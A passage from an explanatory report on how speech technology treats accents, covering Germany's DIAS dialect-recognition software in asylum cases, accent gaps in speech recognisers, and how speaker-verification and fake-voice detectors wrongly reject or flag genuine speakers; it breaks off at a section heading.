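| Nationality | 2020 | 2021 | First half of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syria | 27.0 | 30.9 | 29.3 |
| Iraq | 12.9 | 11.6 | 15.1 |
| Algeria | 9.1 | 7.7 | 4.2 |
| Morocco | 10.9 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
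| Egypt | 18.2 | 33.3 | 40.6 |
| Sudan | 36.0 | 46.2 | 70.6 |
| Yemen | fewer than 10 cases | 8.7 | 72.2 |
| All applicants | 21.3 | 22.5 | 23.7 |

The North African figures are the most informative about errors. Germany rejects most Algerian and Moroccan applicants, so few people have a reason to pose as one. Nearly all of those flagged were therefore probably telling the truth, and the flagged share is close to *f*. In 2021 it was 7.7% for Algerians and 4.5% for Moroccans, well below the 15% a reader might infer from the recognition rate. Either the software recognises Maghrebi Arabic better than the other dialects, or officials overlook some of its mistakes.

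It would be wrong to apply this low rate to Syrians. Syrians usually received protection in those years, which gave others a reason to claim to be Syrian, and some real Syrians speak non-Levantine dialects. Both would raise the flagged share. If *f* for Syrians is about 13%, the 2021 figure implies that a quarter of the claims were false and about a third of those flagged were truthful. If *f* is 25%, as in the example where officials expect every Syrian to sound Levantine, it implies that one claim in ten was false and almost three in four of those flagged were truthful.

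The Syrian figure matters most in the table because Syrians made up 53% of those tested in 2021 and received about 72% of all the flags. The quality of the Levantine recordings is unlikely to be the main cause, because Lebanese people also speak Levantine Arabic and only 9.5% of their results were unsupported in the first half of 2022. Some of the gap could come from Syrian Kurds who took the test in Arabic, their second language. BAMF was planning a Kurdish model at the time.

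### Sudan and Yemen

Sudan has the most consistently poor results, and the simplest explanation is that DIAS has no model of Sudanese Arabic. That can explain why the figure was already 36% in 2020, but not why it doubled within two years, since the model was missing all along.

Small numbers may account for part of the rise, because the outcome figures cover far fewer people than the tests do. The government left out nationalities with fewer than ten cases. In 2021 this applied to stateless people, although about 105 of them had taken the test, so officials had evidently recorded a usable outcome for fewer than one in ten. If the same was true of other groups, the Sudanese percentages may be based on very few people. The smallest groups that would produce them exactly are 9 out of 25, 6 out of 13 and 12 out of 17. The real groups could be larger, but with numbers this small, the rise from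 36% to 46% is no evidence of a change, and even the rise to 71% is weak evidence.

For Yemen, by contrast, the smallest groups that fit the figures are 2 out of 23 in 2021 and 13 out of 18 in the first half of 2022. Even in groups this small, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 times, so something must have changed.

The number of applicants tested who said they were Yemeni grew from about 50 in 2020 to about 470 in 2021, when the results supported nine in ten of them. In early 2022, about 190 were tested in six months, a somewhat lower rate, and most results went against them. A sudden wave of impostors is possible, since Yemenis too had good prospects of protection and people pass on such information. But for false claims to have caused the change, impostors would have had to replace real Yemenis almost completely within a few months.

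Retraining fits the timing better. After BAMF first retrained the Arabic models in 2021, the software flagged Moroccans and Algerians less often and Egyptians, Sudanese and Yemenis more often. Retraining can have this effect if it makes the software stricter about what counts as each listed dialect. A Yemeni whose speech used to be classified as Gulf Arabic, the nearest listed dialect, might then have been classified as "other dialect". The recognition rate would rise, because the test contains only listed dialects, but the results for Yemenis would get worse.

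Officials may also have changed how they read the reports, for example by no longer accepting "Gulf" as a match for Yemen. The published figures don't show whether this happened or the software changed. Either way, the 72% would mostly result from BAMF's procedure, and most of the Yemenis flagged in those months would have been telling the truth.

The overall share barely changed during this time, rising from 21% to 24%, because Yemenis and Sudanese together made up only 3.5% of those tested in early 2022.

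The share of people whose claimed origin is questioned depends heavily on who is tested. In reports from before DIAS, linguists failed to confirm the claimed origin in 54% of the 2016 cases and found a different result in 44% of the 2017 cases, roughly twice the share that DIAS flags. But BAMF orders linguists' reports when an official already has doubts, and runs DIAS on people who simply lack a passport, so the higher share does not mean that linguists are stricter than the software.

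### What changed after 2023

The newest figures come from the Bundesregierung's *Einsatz der Dialekterkennungssoftware DIAS im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2026), published on 20 November 2026.

| Year | DIAS tests | First asylum applications | Tests per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 28,595 | 217,774 | 13.1 |
| 2023 | 43,231 | 329,120 | 13.1 |
| 2024 | 5,376 | 229,751 | 2.3 |
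| 2025 | 2,942 | 113,236 | 2.6 |
| 2026, to 31 October | 2,983 | 56,942 | 5.2 |

The 2022 figure is about 1,000 lower than the one the government gave in 2023. The government had explained earlier that such counts shift when records change, for instance when an applicant hands in a passport.

In the first half of 2023, the software's results did not support the claims of 19% of applicants, down from 22% the year before. BAMF had retrained the models again that year, but Afghans, whom it had tested only since the previous summer, also made up a large share of the total. The three-point fall could come from better software, fewer false claims or a different mix of applicants.

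DIAS tests fell by 88% from 2023 to 2024, while applications fell by 30%. Most offices stopped using the software almost entirely. The Trier office ran about 3,150 tests in 2023 and about six in 2024, when five offices, led by Heidelberg, ran 86% of the remaining tests. This uneven drop suggests that procedural decisions, rather than a shortage of people without passports, caused the decline. It also means an applicant's chance of being tested depended heavily on which office handled the case.

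By 2026 use of the software was rising again relative to applications, and more offices were taking part. Syrians were half of those tested in early 2022, but in 2026 Afghans were the largest group the government reported, at 34%. Algerians made up nearly 16%, up from 2% in 2023.

This is fairly good news for Algerians if the low rates of 2020 to 2022 still hold. For Afghans, BAMF now relies most on the part of DIAS with the fewest recordings and the lowest published recognition rate. Dari and Persian are closely related, and many Afghans have lived in Iran for years or were born there. If the software labels a truthful Afghan's speech as Persian, it may have misclassified his Dari, or he may speak Persian because he grew up in Iran. In either case, an official would be wrong to conclude that he is Iranian.

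The 73% figure is from 2022, when BAMF said it expected further training to improve it. If it has not improved, about a quarter of these recordings get a wrong label. Most of these errors are presumably confusions between Dari and Persian, which officials need to tell apart to distinguish an Afghan from an Iranian.

### The missing evaluation

In December 2017 the government expected evaluation results from the extended trial by the middle of 2018, and planned to involve academic researchers that year. When the researcher who filed the freedom of information request asked for the results in 2022, BAMF replied that an evaluation was "still planned". The technical university in Nuremberg carried one out in 2024. Verfassungsblog reports that by June 2026 BAMF had not published the results or said when it would.

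BAMF also refused to release its data protection impact assessment, which covers the software's risks, arguing that applicants could use the details to practise particular sounds and sentence patterns. This is a reasonable ground for keeping the software's inner workings secret, but not its error rates, because knowing how often DIAS flags truthful Syrians would not help anyone sound Syrian. If applicants can beat the software by practising, it also catches fewer well-prepared impostors than its recognition rate suggests, while truthful people, who have no reason to practise, remain exposed to its mistakes.

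Outsiders can't easily assess the agency's internal checks. In 2018 the government listed spot checks of DIAS results among its quality controls. In 2022 BAMF wrote that native speakers and linguists do not re-examine the software's analyses. Both statements can be true if other staff do the spot checks, but someone who does not know the dialect can only confirm that the procedure was followed.

The EUAA is drawing on the German experience and wants to build a common European language detection tool. Manzotti quotes the agency describing Germany's DIAS software as "providing fast and reliable assessment" of origin. Köver and Biselli (2026) report in *Automatisiert ins Risiko* that German authorities are to use AI for asylum decisions, visas and residence permits.

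BAMF could estimate the missing number without a new experiment. Some applicants hand in a genuine passport after taking the test, and the agency then has to correct its records. For these people it knows both what DIAS reported and which country they come from. The share of them whom DIAS had flagged, counted separately for each nationality, would directly measure *f*. The measurement would be imperfect, because people who can obtain a passport may differ from those who cannot, and citizenship is not the same as where someone learned to speak. But it would show whether the rate for Syrians is closer to 13% or 25%, and whether Yemenis who proved their nationality in 2022 had been flagged like the rest.

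## Do speech recognisers make more errors on some accents?

BAMF has published no error rate for DIAS, but researchers have spent years measuring a related error in speech recognisers, which get more words wrong for some accents than for others. Recognisers don't judge the speaker, but people and other programs act on the transcripts, and an error can make an honest person look dishonest.

### Counting wrong words

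The usual measure is the word error rate, which compares the machine's transcript with a careful human one:

word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) ÷ *N*

*S* is the number of words the machine replaced with others, *D* the number it left out, *I* the number it added and *N* the number the person said. Suppose an applicant says "My brother left Homs on the sixth of March" and the machine writes "My brother left home on the sixteenth March". It has replaced two of the nine words and left out one, so the word error rate is 3 ÷ 9, or 33%.

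The measure counts all errors equally. "Brother left Homs on sixth March" also has three errors, but nobody would misunderstand it. The first transcript loses the city and gets the date wrong by ten days.

The rate can also exceed 100%, because a program can add any number of words that nobody spoke. *Arab Voices* reports rates above 200% for a version of Whisper on several Arabic dialects, where it apparently failed to stop and produced long stretches of extra text.

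Arabic dialects have no standard spelling, which inflates the word error rate further. *Casablanca* (Talafha, Kadaoui and colleagues, 2024) describes Jordanian transcribers who wrote the phrase for "I sent it to her" as one word, two words or three. If the human transcript has three words and the machine writes the phrase as one, the formula counts one replaced word and two missing ones, so the error rate is 100% even though the machine recognised the phrase correctly. Researchers therefore often report the share of wrong characters as well, which is usually much lower.

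### The study that made the gap well known

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black speakers and 42 white speakers. The Black speakers came from Princeville in North Carolina, Washington, DC, and Rochester in New York, and the white speakers came from two places in California. They took 2,141 clips from each group, matched by speaker age, speaker gender and clip length.

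On average, the recognisers got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's did best, with 27% and 15%, and Apple's did worst, with 45% and 23%. The difference was larger for unusable transcripts, if that means those with more than half their words wrong. These made up 23% of the transcripts for Black speakers and 1.6% for white speakers.

The error rate depended on how people spoke. A linguist counted features of African American English, such as "he a pastor" for "he's a pastor", in 150 of the clips. These features were rarest in Rochester, where the median error rate was 20%, close to the Californian rates, and most common in Princeville, where the median was 38%.

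The researchers then asked whether pronunciation or grammar caused the errors. Recognisers of the time combined a model of sounds with a language model, which predicts the words likely to come next. The language models did not seem to be at fault. The recognisers' vocabularies covered 98% to 99% of the words that either group used, and three publicly available language models predicted the Black speakers' words slightly better overall than the other group's, although they handled phrases like "he a pastor" badly.

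The strongest evidence came from 206 pairs of recordings in which a Black speaker and a white speaker said the same short phrase, such as "and then a lot of the". The five companies' recognisers had an average error rate of about 19% for the Black speakers and 10% for the white speakers. Since the words were the same, the difference had to come from the sound of the recordings, and the researchers attributed it to pronunciation and rhythm.

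Comparing recognition errors on phrases that two groups share can show that pronunciation alone causes errors, but it cannot rule out errors caused by grammar, because the shared phrases are mostly ones where the groups' grammar coincides. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, measured the effects of both pronunciation and grammar in 10,036 utterances by 223 speakers, using five recognisers. A missing "is" or "are" raised an utterance's error rate more than a shortened word ending, such as "tes'" for "test". Shortened endings mostly affected recognition of the word they occurred in.

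Some of the grammar effect may be harmless, since a recogniser that writes "she is happy" for "she happy" adds a word without changing the meaning. Larger versions of the same recognisers made fewer errors overall but did not consistently handle either feature better.

### Accent or recording quality?

Some of the gap may come from the recordings. The Princeville interviews in the 2020 study were on cassette tape, while the others were digital. *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance* (Li, Cohen and Pakhomov, 2024) tested this by comparing the tapes with a documentary for which filmmakers had interviewed Black residents of Princeville using professional equipment. Whisper got 56% of words wrong on the tapes and 29% on 316 utterances from the film.

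Recording quality seems to have exaggerated the gap but not created it. People may speak more carefully for a film crew, and editors may pick those who are easy to follow, so better sound probably does not explain the whole difference. Tape also cannot explain the high median error rate of 31% in Washington, where the 2020 study used digital recordings from 2016.

For a person on the telephone, though, the line and background noise may matter more than the accent. Haq, Rudovic and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Accent Gap*, asked 90 people to record banking questions for the British bank NatWest, then added noise and other disturbances by computer. The average error rate was 6% on the clean recordings, 13% on a simulated phone line and 29% when several problems occurred together. In ten of the eleven recogniser set-ups, the error rates for the best and worst accent groups differed by only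 1.5 to 3.3 percentage points. In the eleventh, which processed the sound in one-second pieces, the error rate was 22% for Scottish speakers and about 13% for everyone else. The same model's error rate on Scottish speech was 11% when it had the whole recording before transcribing it.

Speaking softly can have a similar effect. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) compared dictation systems, two of which had error rates of 7.4% and 7.3% on ordinary quiet recordings. When people whispered, the rates rose to 34.7% and 8.8%, and nearly all the extra errors were missing words. If an applicant lowers his voice to talk about something painful, part of his account could be missing from the transcript.

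### Has the gap narrowed?

*AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (Beck, Beranek and colleagues, 2026), from the speech technology firm AppTek, is the fairest recent comparison because the speakers all used the same online platform. The team recorded 156 people, covering fourteen English accents, as they acted out customer service calls, and tested twelve recognisers with downloadable weights on the recordings.

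| Study and recognisers | Speakers compared | Word error rates | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koenecke and colleagues, average of five | Black and white American | 35% and 19% | 16 | 1.8 |
| Beck and colleagues, average of twelve | African American and general American English | 10.1% and 7.1% | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Beck and colleagues, average of twelve | Scottish and general American | 14.1% and 7.1% | 7.0 | 2.0 |
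| Beck and colleagues, average of twelve | Chinese and general American | 14.6% and 7.1% | 7.5 | 2.1 |
| Beck and colleagues, most accurate model | Scottish and general American | 11.1% and 5.0% | 6.1 | 2.2 |

For African American English, the gap in error rates, measured in percentage points, is less than a fifth of what it was in 2020, and the ratio between the rates has fallen too. But the two studies used different people and situations, and someone hired to act out a call may use less dialect than someone chatting with an interviewer.

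The absolute gap measures how many more misheard words a caller can expect, and the ratio measures how unequally the remaining errors fall. The two can move in opposite directions. Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR, the most accurate of the twelve, made fewer errors on Scottish speech than the average model, but it reduced errors on general American speech by a larger proportion, so its ratio was higher. Australians had the lowest error rate of any group, 6.2%, below that of general American speakers.

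In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of changing speakers by running sixteen recognisers, released between 2021 and 2025, on the same eight sets of recordings, mostly of people who speak English as a second language. In each set they compared standard American or southern British English with the accent with the most errors. The average gap ranged from 9 points, for Irish speakers, to 26 points, for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*.

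The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. In the one with Irish speakers, it widened again to its historical average with the latest models. In the other, even the model that did best on Vietnamese-accented English had a gap of 10 points.

These results are good evidence that newer recognisers are not automatically fairer. They are weaker evidence about the best recogniser available in each year, because some of the later models had other aims. Meta built MMS, for example, to cover more languages, and its error rate on one accent was 65 points higher than that of the model released before it. Newer recognisers may not be fairer partly because developers seldom test them on a variety of accents. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 tests that developers reported for these models, and only 12 took a variety of accents into account.

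### Arabic dialects

Recognisers do much worse on the everyday Arabic that asylum applicants speak. For *Almieyar* (2026), Ghahroodi, Madkoor and colleagues asked speakers of 17 dialects to describe pictures, much as applicants do for DIAS, and tested twelve recognisers on the recordings. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4o-transcribe, got 35% of words wrong overall. Its error rate was 28% for a group that combined Iraqi Arabic with the Arabic of south-western Iran, 34% for Levantine and 50% for Egyptian. Whisper's large version had error rates of 47.5% for the Iraqi group and 53.5% for Levantine.

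*Arab Voices* tested the same version of Whisper on other recordings and found the reverse, with error rates of 33% on Levantine and 120% on the main Iraqi variety. Most of the Iraqi speech in that collection comes from telephone conversations, which may account for much of the difference. Neither study can therefore establish which dialect is hardest to recognise.

The gap between any dialect and standard Arabic is clearer. In *Arab Voices*, the lowest error rate of any recogniser was 10% on standard Arabic, 24% on Levantine and about 80% on Moroccan. An applicant who speaks formally therefore gets a better transcript than if he talked as he does at home, but he gives a dialect analyst less reliable evidence.

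An official's expectations can also affect the transcript. Researchers at MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, found that a recogniser did better when it identified the dialect itself than when they specified the dialect. One of them suggested in MBZUAI's *How dialectal pretraining improves Arabic automatic speech recognition* (2025) that some of the dialect labels may have been wrong. An office that set its recogniser to Levantine for every Syrian would mislabel the speech of the man from the Iraqi border.

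A high word error rate does not always mean that a model has misunderstood the speaker. In *PolySpeech-100* (2026), a test of speech understanding, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 98% on Iraqi Arabic but only 70% on Moroccan Arabic. However, a single wrong name or date can decide an asylum case.

### From a mishearing to a suspicion

These studies all measure transcription, and none tested whether anyone took a misheard speaker for a fraud. The link between being misheard and being taken for a fraud therefore rests on separate findings and partly on inference.

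Speech recognisers often get names and similar specific terms wrong in accented speech. *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness* (2026) examined 282 recorded utterances in Nigerian-accented English that contained such terms, and found at least one term wrong in 52% of them. In *Beyond WER*, Husain, Pandey and Singh (2026) studied conversational English from India, Indonesia and Latin America. Their starting model recognised 53% to 55% of such terms, and training it on recordings rich in them raised this to between 80% and 85%. These errors are common for the speakers studied, but neither result includes a comparison with unaccented speech, so they don't show how much of the problem is due to accent.

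Misheard numbers can be harder to notice than garbled names, because a garbled name tends to produce a request to repeat it. In the NatWest tests, recognisers repeatedly turned "60" into "sixteen" or "six". A customer who asked about the last 60 days of spending could get an answer about 16 days, with no sign of an error.

Suppose a bank's automated phone agent asks callers for a name, a birth date and a postcode. It recognises each item correctly 95% of the time for speakers with one accent and 85% of the time for speakers with another. If the errors are independent, 14% of genuine customers in the first group will fail at least one item, compared with 39% in the second, so a ten-point gap on each item becomes a 24-point gap on the whole check.

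Letting callers repeat each item once would cut the failures to under 1% and about 7% if the errors were random, but a recogniser that hears "sixteen" for "60" may well do so again. *τ-Elicitation* (2026) tested voice agents that take down callers' details, built on models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The agents got 42% to 69% of the details wrong at first. When they checked a wrong entry by reading it back or asking for a spelling, they corrected it only 24% to 37% of the time. Success also varied by 15 to 28 points between the callers' voices, and no agent checked more often with the voice it handled worst. But the test used only five voices, and after a statistical correction the differences between them were clear for only one agent.

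In the simulated calls of *EVA-Bench* (2026), seven of the agents correctly authenticated the caller in 60% to 89% of all calls, and in 73% to 94% of the calls they finished properly. *EVA-Bench* does not break these figures down by accent, and identity checks can fail for reasons other than mishearing. It is reasonable to infer from the transcription studies that callers with some accents fail more often. It is unknown how often a bank then treats the caller as a suspected impostor instead of passing the call to a colleague.

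Recognition errors can also affect judgements through the written record. In the example of the brother from Homs, the transcript gives his departure date as the sixteenth. If the applicant later says the sixth, an official who reads both will see a contradiction that exists only because of the transcript. Again, the studies here support parts of this explanation. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) found that errors in automatic subtitles led people to rate the speaker and what the speaker said less favourably.

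Recognition errors can also change an automated assessment of a person. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) used software to rate how well tutors talked to their students. Black tutors scored higher than white tutors when the software rated human transcripts, but not when it rated machine transcripts. The recogniser made more errors on the Black tutors' speech, which led the software to misjudge it. Retraining the recogniser on Black speech reduced the problem but did not remove it.

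Nobody in these studies judged whether a speaker was lying, so we can only infer that a worse rating would lead to disbelief in an asylum case. That inference is plausible where few people check machine-made text. According to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 report by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, the Home Office uses AI to summarise the case in every asylum decision without telling the applicants. Its specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. The report covers summaries, not speech recognition, but such limited checking would be unlikely to catch a misheard date in the material being summarised.

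Being misheard can also change how people talk. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, studied African Americans whose devices often failed to recognise their speech, and found that the failures made them feel like outsiders. According to Mojarad and Tang, such users adjust their speech so that the machine will recognise it. An applicant who did the same in a recorded interview would sound less like people from the place he comes from, and could do worse on a dialect test of that recording as a result.

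## Do voice checks and fake-voice detectors suspect some real speakers more than others?

Some banks check whether a customer's voice fits their records, so a genuine customer's voice can make a bank suspicious, just as a misheard postcode can.

### Voices that do not fit the customer record

VICE's *Bank Security Measures Are Making Life Difficult for Trans Customers* describes two customers of BMO, a Canadian bank. Julien Johnson, who is non-binary, could not get into an account because an operator thought Johnson's voice was too deep. A call to a more sympathetic operator solved the problem. Enok Ripley, a transgender artist in Montreal whose voice had changed during hormone therapy, had a harder time. The operator asked about past jobs and addresses, put the call on hold for a long time and then told Ripley to take two pieces of identification to a branch in Alberta, thousands of kilometres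 away. The bank had locked the account, and Ripley left it suspended for about a month.

In both cases a person, not a machine, judged the voice. A BMO operator who spoke to VICE anonymously said that staff routinely compare a caller's voice with the gender in the bank's records. She thought a mismatch alone was no reason to refuse service, and that correct answers to further questions should have cleared Ripley. The check works much like origin analysis. The record lists the customer as a woman, and the operator, who has an idea of how women sound, treats a deep voice as a mismatch.

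Staff also had a reason to refuse when in doubt. According to the operator, employees who let an impostor into an account often lose their jobs, while those who turn away a genuine customer rarely if ever do. BMO told VICE that it had since adjusted some of its procedures. TD, another Canadian bank, offered to stop using voice as a security measure, but only for customers who told the bank about their situation.

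In a case at Santander, it is less clear whether software or a person judged the voice. Sophia Reis, a trans woman who had already updated her name and details, tried to send a friend £72, and the bank blocked the payment and froze her account, according to *A Biometric Horror Story That Banks (and other authenticators) Better Learn From* (Sloane, 2018). She said staff told her that her voice did not match her profile because it sounded masculine. Sloane treats this as a failure of voice biometrics, but the facts fit a human listener at least as well, because software that compares a caller with the customer's own earlier recording doesn't need to decide whether the voice is masculine.

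The expectation in the BMO and Santander cases was about gender. An operator who sees a foreign name or birthplace on the screen could form a similar expectation about accent, but these cases are not evidence that operators do.

### How software compares two voices

Speaker verification software compares the caller with a recording the customer made earlier. Engineers train a neural network on recordings of many people until it can turn any recording into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that is similar for two recordings of the same person. The program treats the two lists as arrows and measures how closely they point in the same direction:

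similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Here *a* and *b* are the two embeddings. The program multiplies them number by number, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the lengths of both arrows. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and close to 0 if they are nearly at right angles. The bank accepts the caller if the result is above a threshold.

A voice check can reject a genuine customer or accept an impostor. Raising the threshold for acceptance produces more wrong rejections and fewer wrong acceptances. Researchers usually compare systems by their equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the rates of wrong rejection and wrong acceptance are the same. At an equal error rate of 5%, the software rejects 5% of genuine customers and accepts 5% of impostors.

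A bank has no reason to choose that particular threshold. It can weigh the two mistakes with a standard formula, which Shangguan, Xu and Wang (2026), in *OpenSVBench*, use alongside the equal error rate:

average cost per call = (cost of a wrong rejection × share of callers who are genuine × share of them rejected) + (cost of a wrong acceptance × share of callers who are impostors × share of them accepted)

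Suppose one caller in 1,000 is an impostor, a wrong rejection costs the bank £10 in staff time and a wrong acceptance costs £5,000. A threshold that rejects 1% of genuine customers and accepts 10% of impostors costs about 60p per call on average. A stricter one that rejects 5% of customers and accepts 1% of impostors costs about 55p. The stricter threshold saves the bank money, although it turns away five times as many genuine customers. If wrong rejections cost the bank almost nothing, as they did BMO's operators, it would set the threshold higher still.

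### Rejections by accent and nationality

A shared threshold can treat groups differently even if the software separates genuine callers from impostors equally well in each. Suppose a bank accepts callers with similarity scores above 0.60. Among customers with a common accent, genuine callers average 0.75 and impostors 0.40. Among customers with a rarer accent, all the scores are 0.15 lower. Genuine callers in that group average 0.60, so about half of them fail. If the rarer group's scores were instead 0.15 higher than the first group's, hardly any genuine caller would fail, but impostors would average 0.55 and far more of them would get in, leaving the group less protected from fraud.

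Estevez and Ferrer (2022), in *Study on the Fairness of Speaker Verification Systems on Underrepresented Accents*, tested several systems on English speakers with accents from different countries. The systems separated voices reasonably well in every group, but their calibration was much worse for some accents that were rare in the training data. Calibration lets a bank convert a score into a correct likelihood ratio. Because it was worse for some accents, the same score meant different things for different accents. Balancing the data reduced the problem.

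Hutiri and Ding (2022), in *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition*, grouped speakers by sex and by nationality, which is only a rough stand-in for accent. One model did worse for Indian women than for speakers overall at every possible threshold. For other groups, including British women and Indian men, one of the two error rates rose sharply at the threshold that worked best overall.

Shangguan and colleagues tested 18 publicly available systems under eleven conditions, including noise, distance from the microphone and short clips. Accent and dialect were the second hardest condition, with an average equal error rate of 24.8%. The leading systems had error rates of 20% to 22%, while some systems now get below 1% on the field's best-known test.

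These figures do not mean that software rejects a quarter of customers with an accent. The accent test uses one collection of English accents from around the world and one of Chinese dialects, with no matched group of speakers with a standard accent. The recordings may also be hard for other reasons, and Shangguan and colleagues warn against treating any condition as an isolated cause. Training data matters too, as a system trained on the Chinese collection had an error rate of 12% on those dialects and 29% on the English accents.

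Kamel, Dutta and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty in *InterBias-SV*. They tested recordings of accented English, but their comparison speakers came from a different collection, so they did not count the difference as an effect of accent.

### Customers who do not sound like themselves

A customer may enrol their voice in careful English, then call months later from a noisy street, talking the way they do at home. The software then has to match two different ways the same person speaks.

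Kamel and colleagues measured a similar mismatch with emotional speech. The average equal error rate was 8.3% when both recordings were neutral, 25.6% when one was neutral and the other fearful, and 19.1% when both were fearful. Five of their twelve models had no special training in telling speakers apart, which inflates the averages. But a customer may well sound frightened after just discovering a theft, which is when a rejection would do the most harm.

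Accent may have a similar effect. *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about cloned voices, used five embedding models to compare 20 speakers of heavily accented Mandarin with 20 speakers of standard Mandarin. All five models placed accented speakers further from their clones than standard speakers were from theirs, three of them significantly. The difference disappeared after adjusting for how much each speaker's own recordings varied. This suggests that the software may score recordings of the same accented speaker as less similar to each other, which would make it harder for a genuine customer to match their own enrolment. However, the two groups came from different collections, so the accented recordings may have been less uniform for that reason.

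The evidence on foreign accents is mixed. In *FROST-EMA* (2025), a study of Finnish and Russian speech, the equal error rate for women fell from 5.2% in their first language to 3.3% in their second, while the rate for men rose from 3.3% to 4.3%. When speakers imitated a foreign accent, the rate was 6.5% for women and 3.6% for men. The study was small, so the changes between first and second language may not mean much.

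### Real voices flagged as fake

Voice cloning has given banks a reason to check whether a caller is a real person. A fake-voice detector learns from recordings of real and synthetic speech and gives each new recording a score, and software flags those beyond a threshold. Bias here usually means that the detector flags real speech from some groups more often than from others. A detector can also miss more fakes of some people's voices, making those people easier to impersonate. Human listeners make the same mistakes. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), their accuracy on genuine recordings was 64.1%, down from 72.7% in 2021.

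Where cloned voices are rare, even a good detector flags more real callers than fake ones. If one call in 1,000 uses a cloned voice, and the detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of real callers, about 96% of its flags are wrong. If it wrongly flags 10% of real callers with a particular accent, about 99% of the flags on callers with that accent are wrong. An official who follows up flags would see little difference between 96% and 99%, but a real caller with that accent would be flagged five times as often as other real callers.

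In *FairSSD*, Yadav, Bhagtani and colleagues (2024) ran six detectors on about 0.9 million real English recordings from Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of volunteer recordings. To compare accents, they used only speakers in their twenties, with 4,900 clips from women and 8,100 from men for each accent. They set each detector's threshold at the point where its two error rates were equal on a standard benchmark.

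The table shows two detectors that performed well on the benchmark. Each figure is the difference, in percentage points, between a group's false positive rate and that of the accent the detector flagged least among speakers of the same sex.

| Accent | Wav2Vec2-AASIST, women | Wav2Vec2-AASIST, men | PS3DT, women | PS3DT, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian | 0 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
| American | 7.8 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
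| British | 12.4 | 5.1 | 20.2 | 11.5 |
| Australian | 40.0 | 0 | 36.9 | 10.0 |
| South Asian | 52.3 | 33.3 | 25.2 | 6.1 |

Wav2Vec2-AASIST had the lowest error rate of the six on the benchmark, 0.23%. But the share of real recordings it flagged as fake was 52 percentage points higher for South Asian women than for Canadian women, so it must have flagged at least 52% of the real recordings of South Asian women.

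The size of the gap depends on the threshold. When Yadav and colleagues let 8% of the benchmark's fakes through, the gap between South Asian and Canadian women halved to 27 points. The two groups' equal error rates differed by 16 points, a difference that remains even if each group has its own best threshold.

A gap near zero can also be misleading. One older detector flagged practically every real recording, so it treated all accents alike but was useless. Another had gaps of about one point at most, but it flagged 96% of real recordings of people who stutter, so it may have flagged nearly everyone.

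Yadav and colleagues write that the detectors were most accurate on American accents, possibly because American speech dominates the training data. Their figures support this only loosely. American speakers had fairly low error rates on average, but none of the six detectors had its lowest equal error rate on American men or women, and two did best on South Asian speakers. They also conclude that detectors flag South Asian and Australian speakers more than others. For the two detectors in the table, that holds among women but not among men. Wav2Vec2-AASIST flagged Australian men least, and PS3DT flagged British men most.

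### Accent or audio file?

Yadav and colleagues matched the groups by age, sex and number of clips, but not by microphone or room. This matters in their stuttering test, where the six detectors flagged, on average, 82% of real recordings of people who stutter. Those recordings came from podcasts, while the fluent comparison speech came from the benchmark on which the researchers had trained and tuned the detectors. Stuttering probably contributed, since long pauses and repeated syllables are unusual in the training data, but podcast production could account for much of the difference.

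Later work makes that explanation more plausible. In *AUDDT* (2025), a toolkit for testing detectors, one detector flagged 82% of real recordings as fake after ordinary software had cleaned up the sound. The same detector was 96% accurate on HABLA, a collection of accented speech, well above its 71% average on collections of fake speech. This is only mildly reassuring about accent, because accuracy includes results on fakes as well as real recordings, so a detector can score well while flagging many real speakers.

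*Cloned Voices, Real Consequences* (Gris, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) tested three fake-voice detectors on 2,000 real recordings from Brazil's Chamber of Deputies. The 40 speakers were evenly divided between men and women and among the country's five regions. Two of the detectors flagged more than 90% of the untouched recordings as fake. The best one flagged 42%, although its error rate on the usual benchmark is about 1%.

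The researchers then compressed some of the files, as phones and messaging apps do, and converted them back. The best detector flagged 18.7% of real recordings after MP3 compression and 94.8% after OGG compression. These figures can't be compared directly with the 42%, because about three quarters of the real files eligible for compression had already gone through sound-cleaning software. But the researchers chose the files for both formats in the same way, so the 76-point difference between MP3 and OGG is hard to explain except by the format. One cleaning program, without any compression, caused the detector to flag 98.9% of real recordings.

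By comparison, the equal error rate differed by 2.9 points between men and women, and by 2.3 points between the regions with the highest and lowest rates. Gris and colleagues conclude that how a recording is made or processed matters much more than who is speaking. That is probably right for these detectors, but their ranking compares different measures. They report differences in the share of fakes caught for the factors they rank highest, and differences in equal error rate for sex and region. Equal error rate combines missed fakes with flagged real speakers, so it can't show whether the detector flagged deputies from one region more often.

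Comparing regions is also a weak test of the effect of accent. Each region had eight speakers, all experienced public speakers in a formal setting, where regional features tend to fade. Yadav and colleagues found a 16-point gap in equal error rate between Canadian and South Asian women, but their comparison involved many more recordings and much larger differences in accent.

The two explanations can also combine. People with the same accent may use similar phones, call over the same networks or send voice messages through the same app. If a bank's detector reacts to the compression, it will flag that group more often, and this harms those customers as much as if it had reacted to their accent.

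### Languages and age

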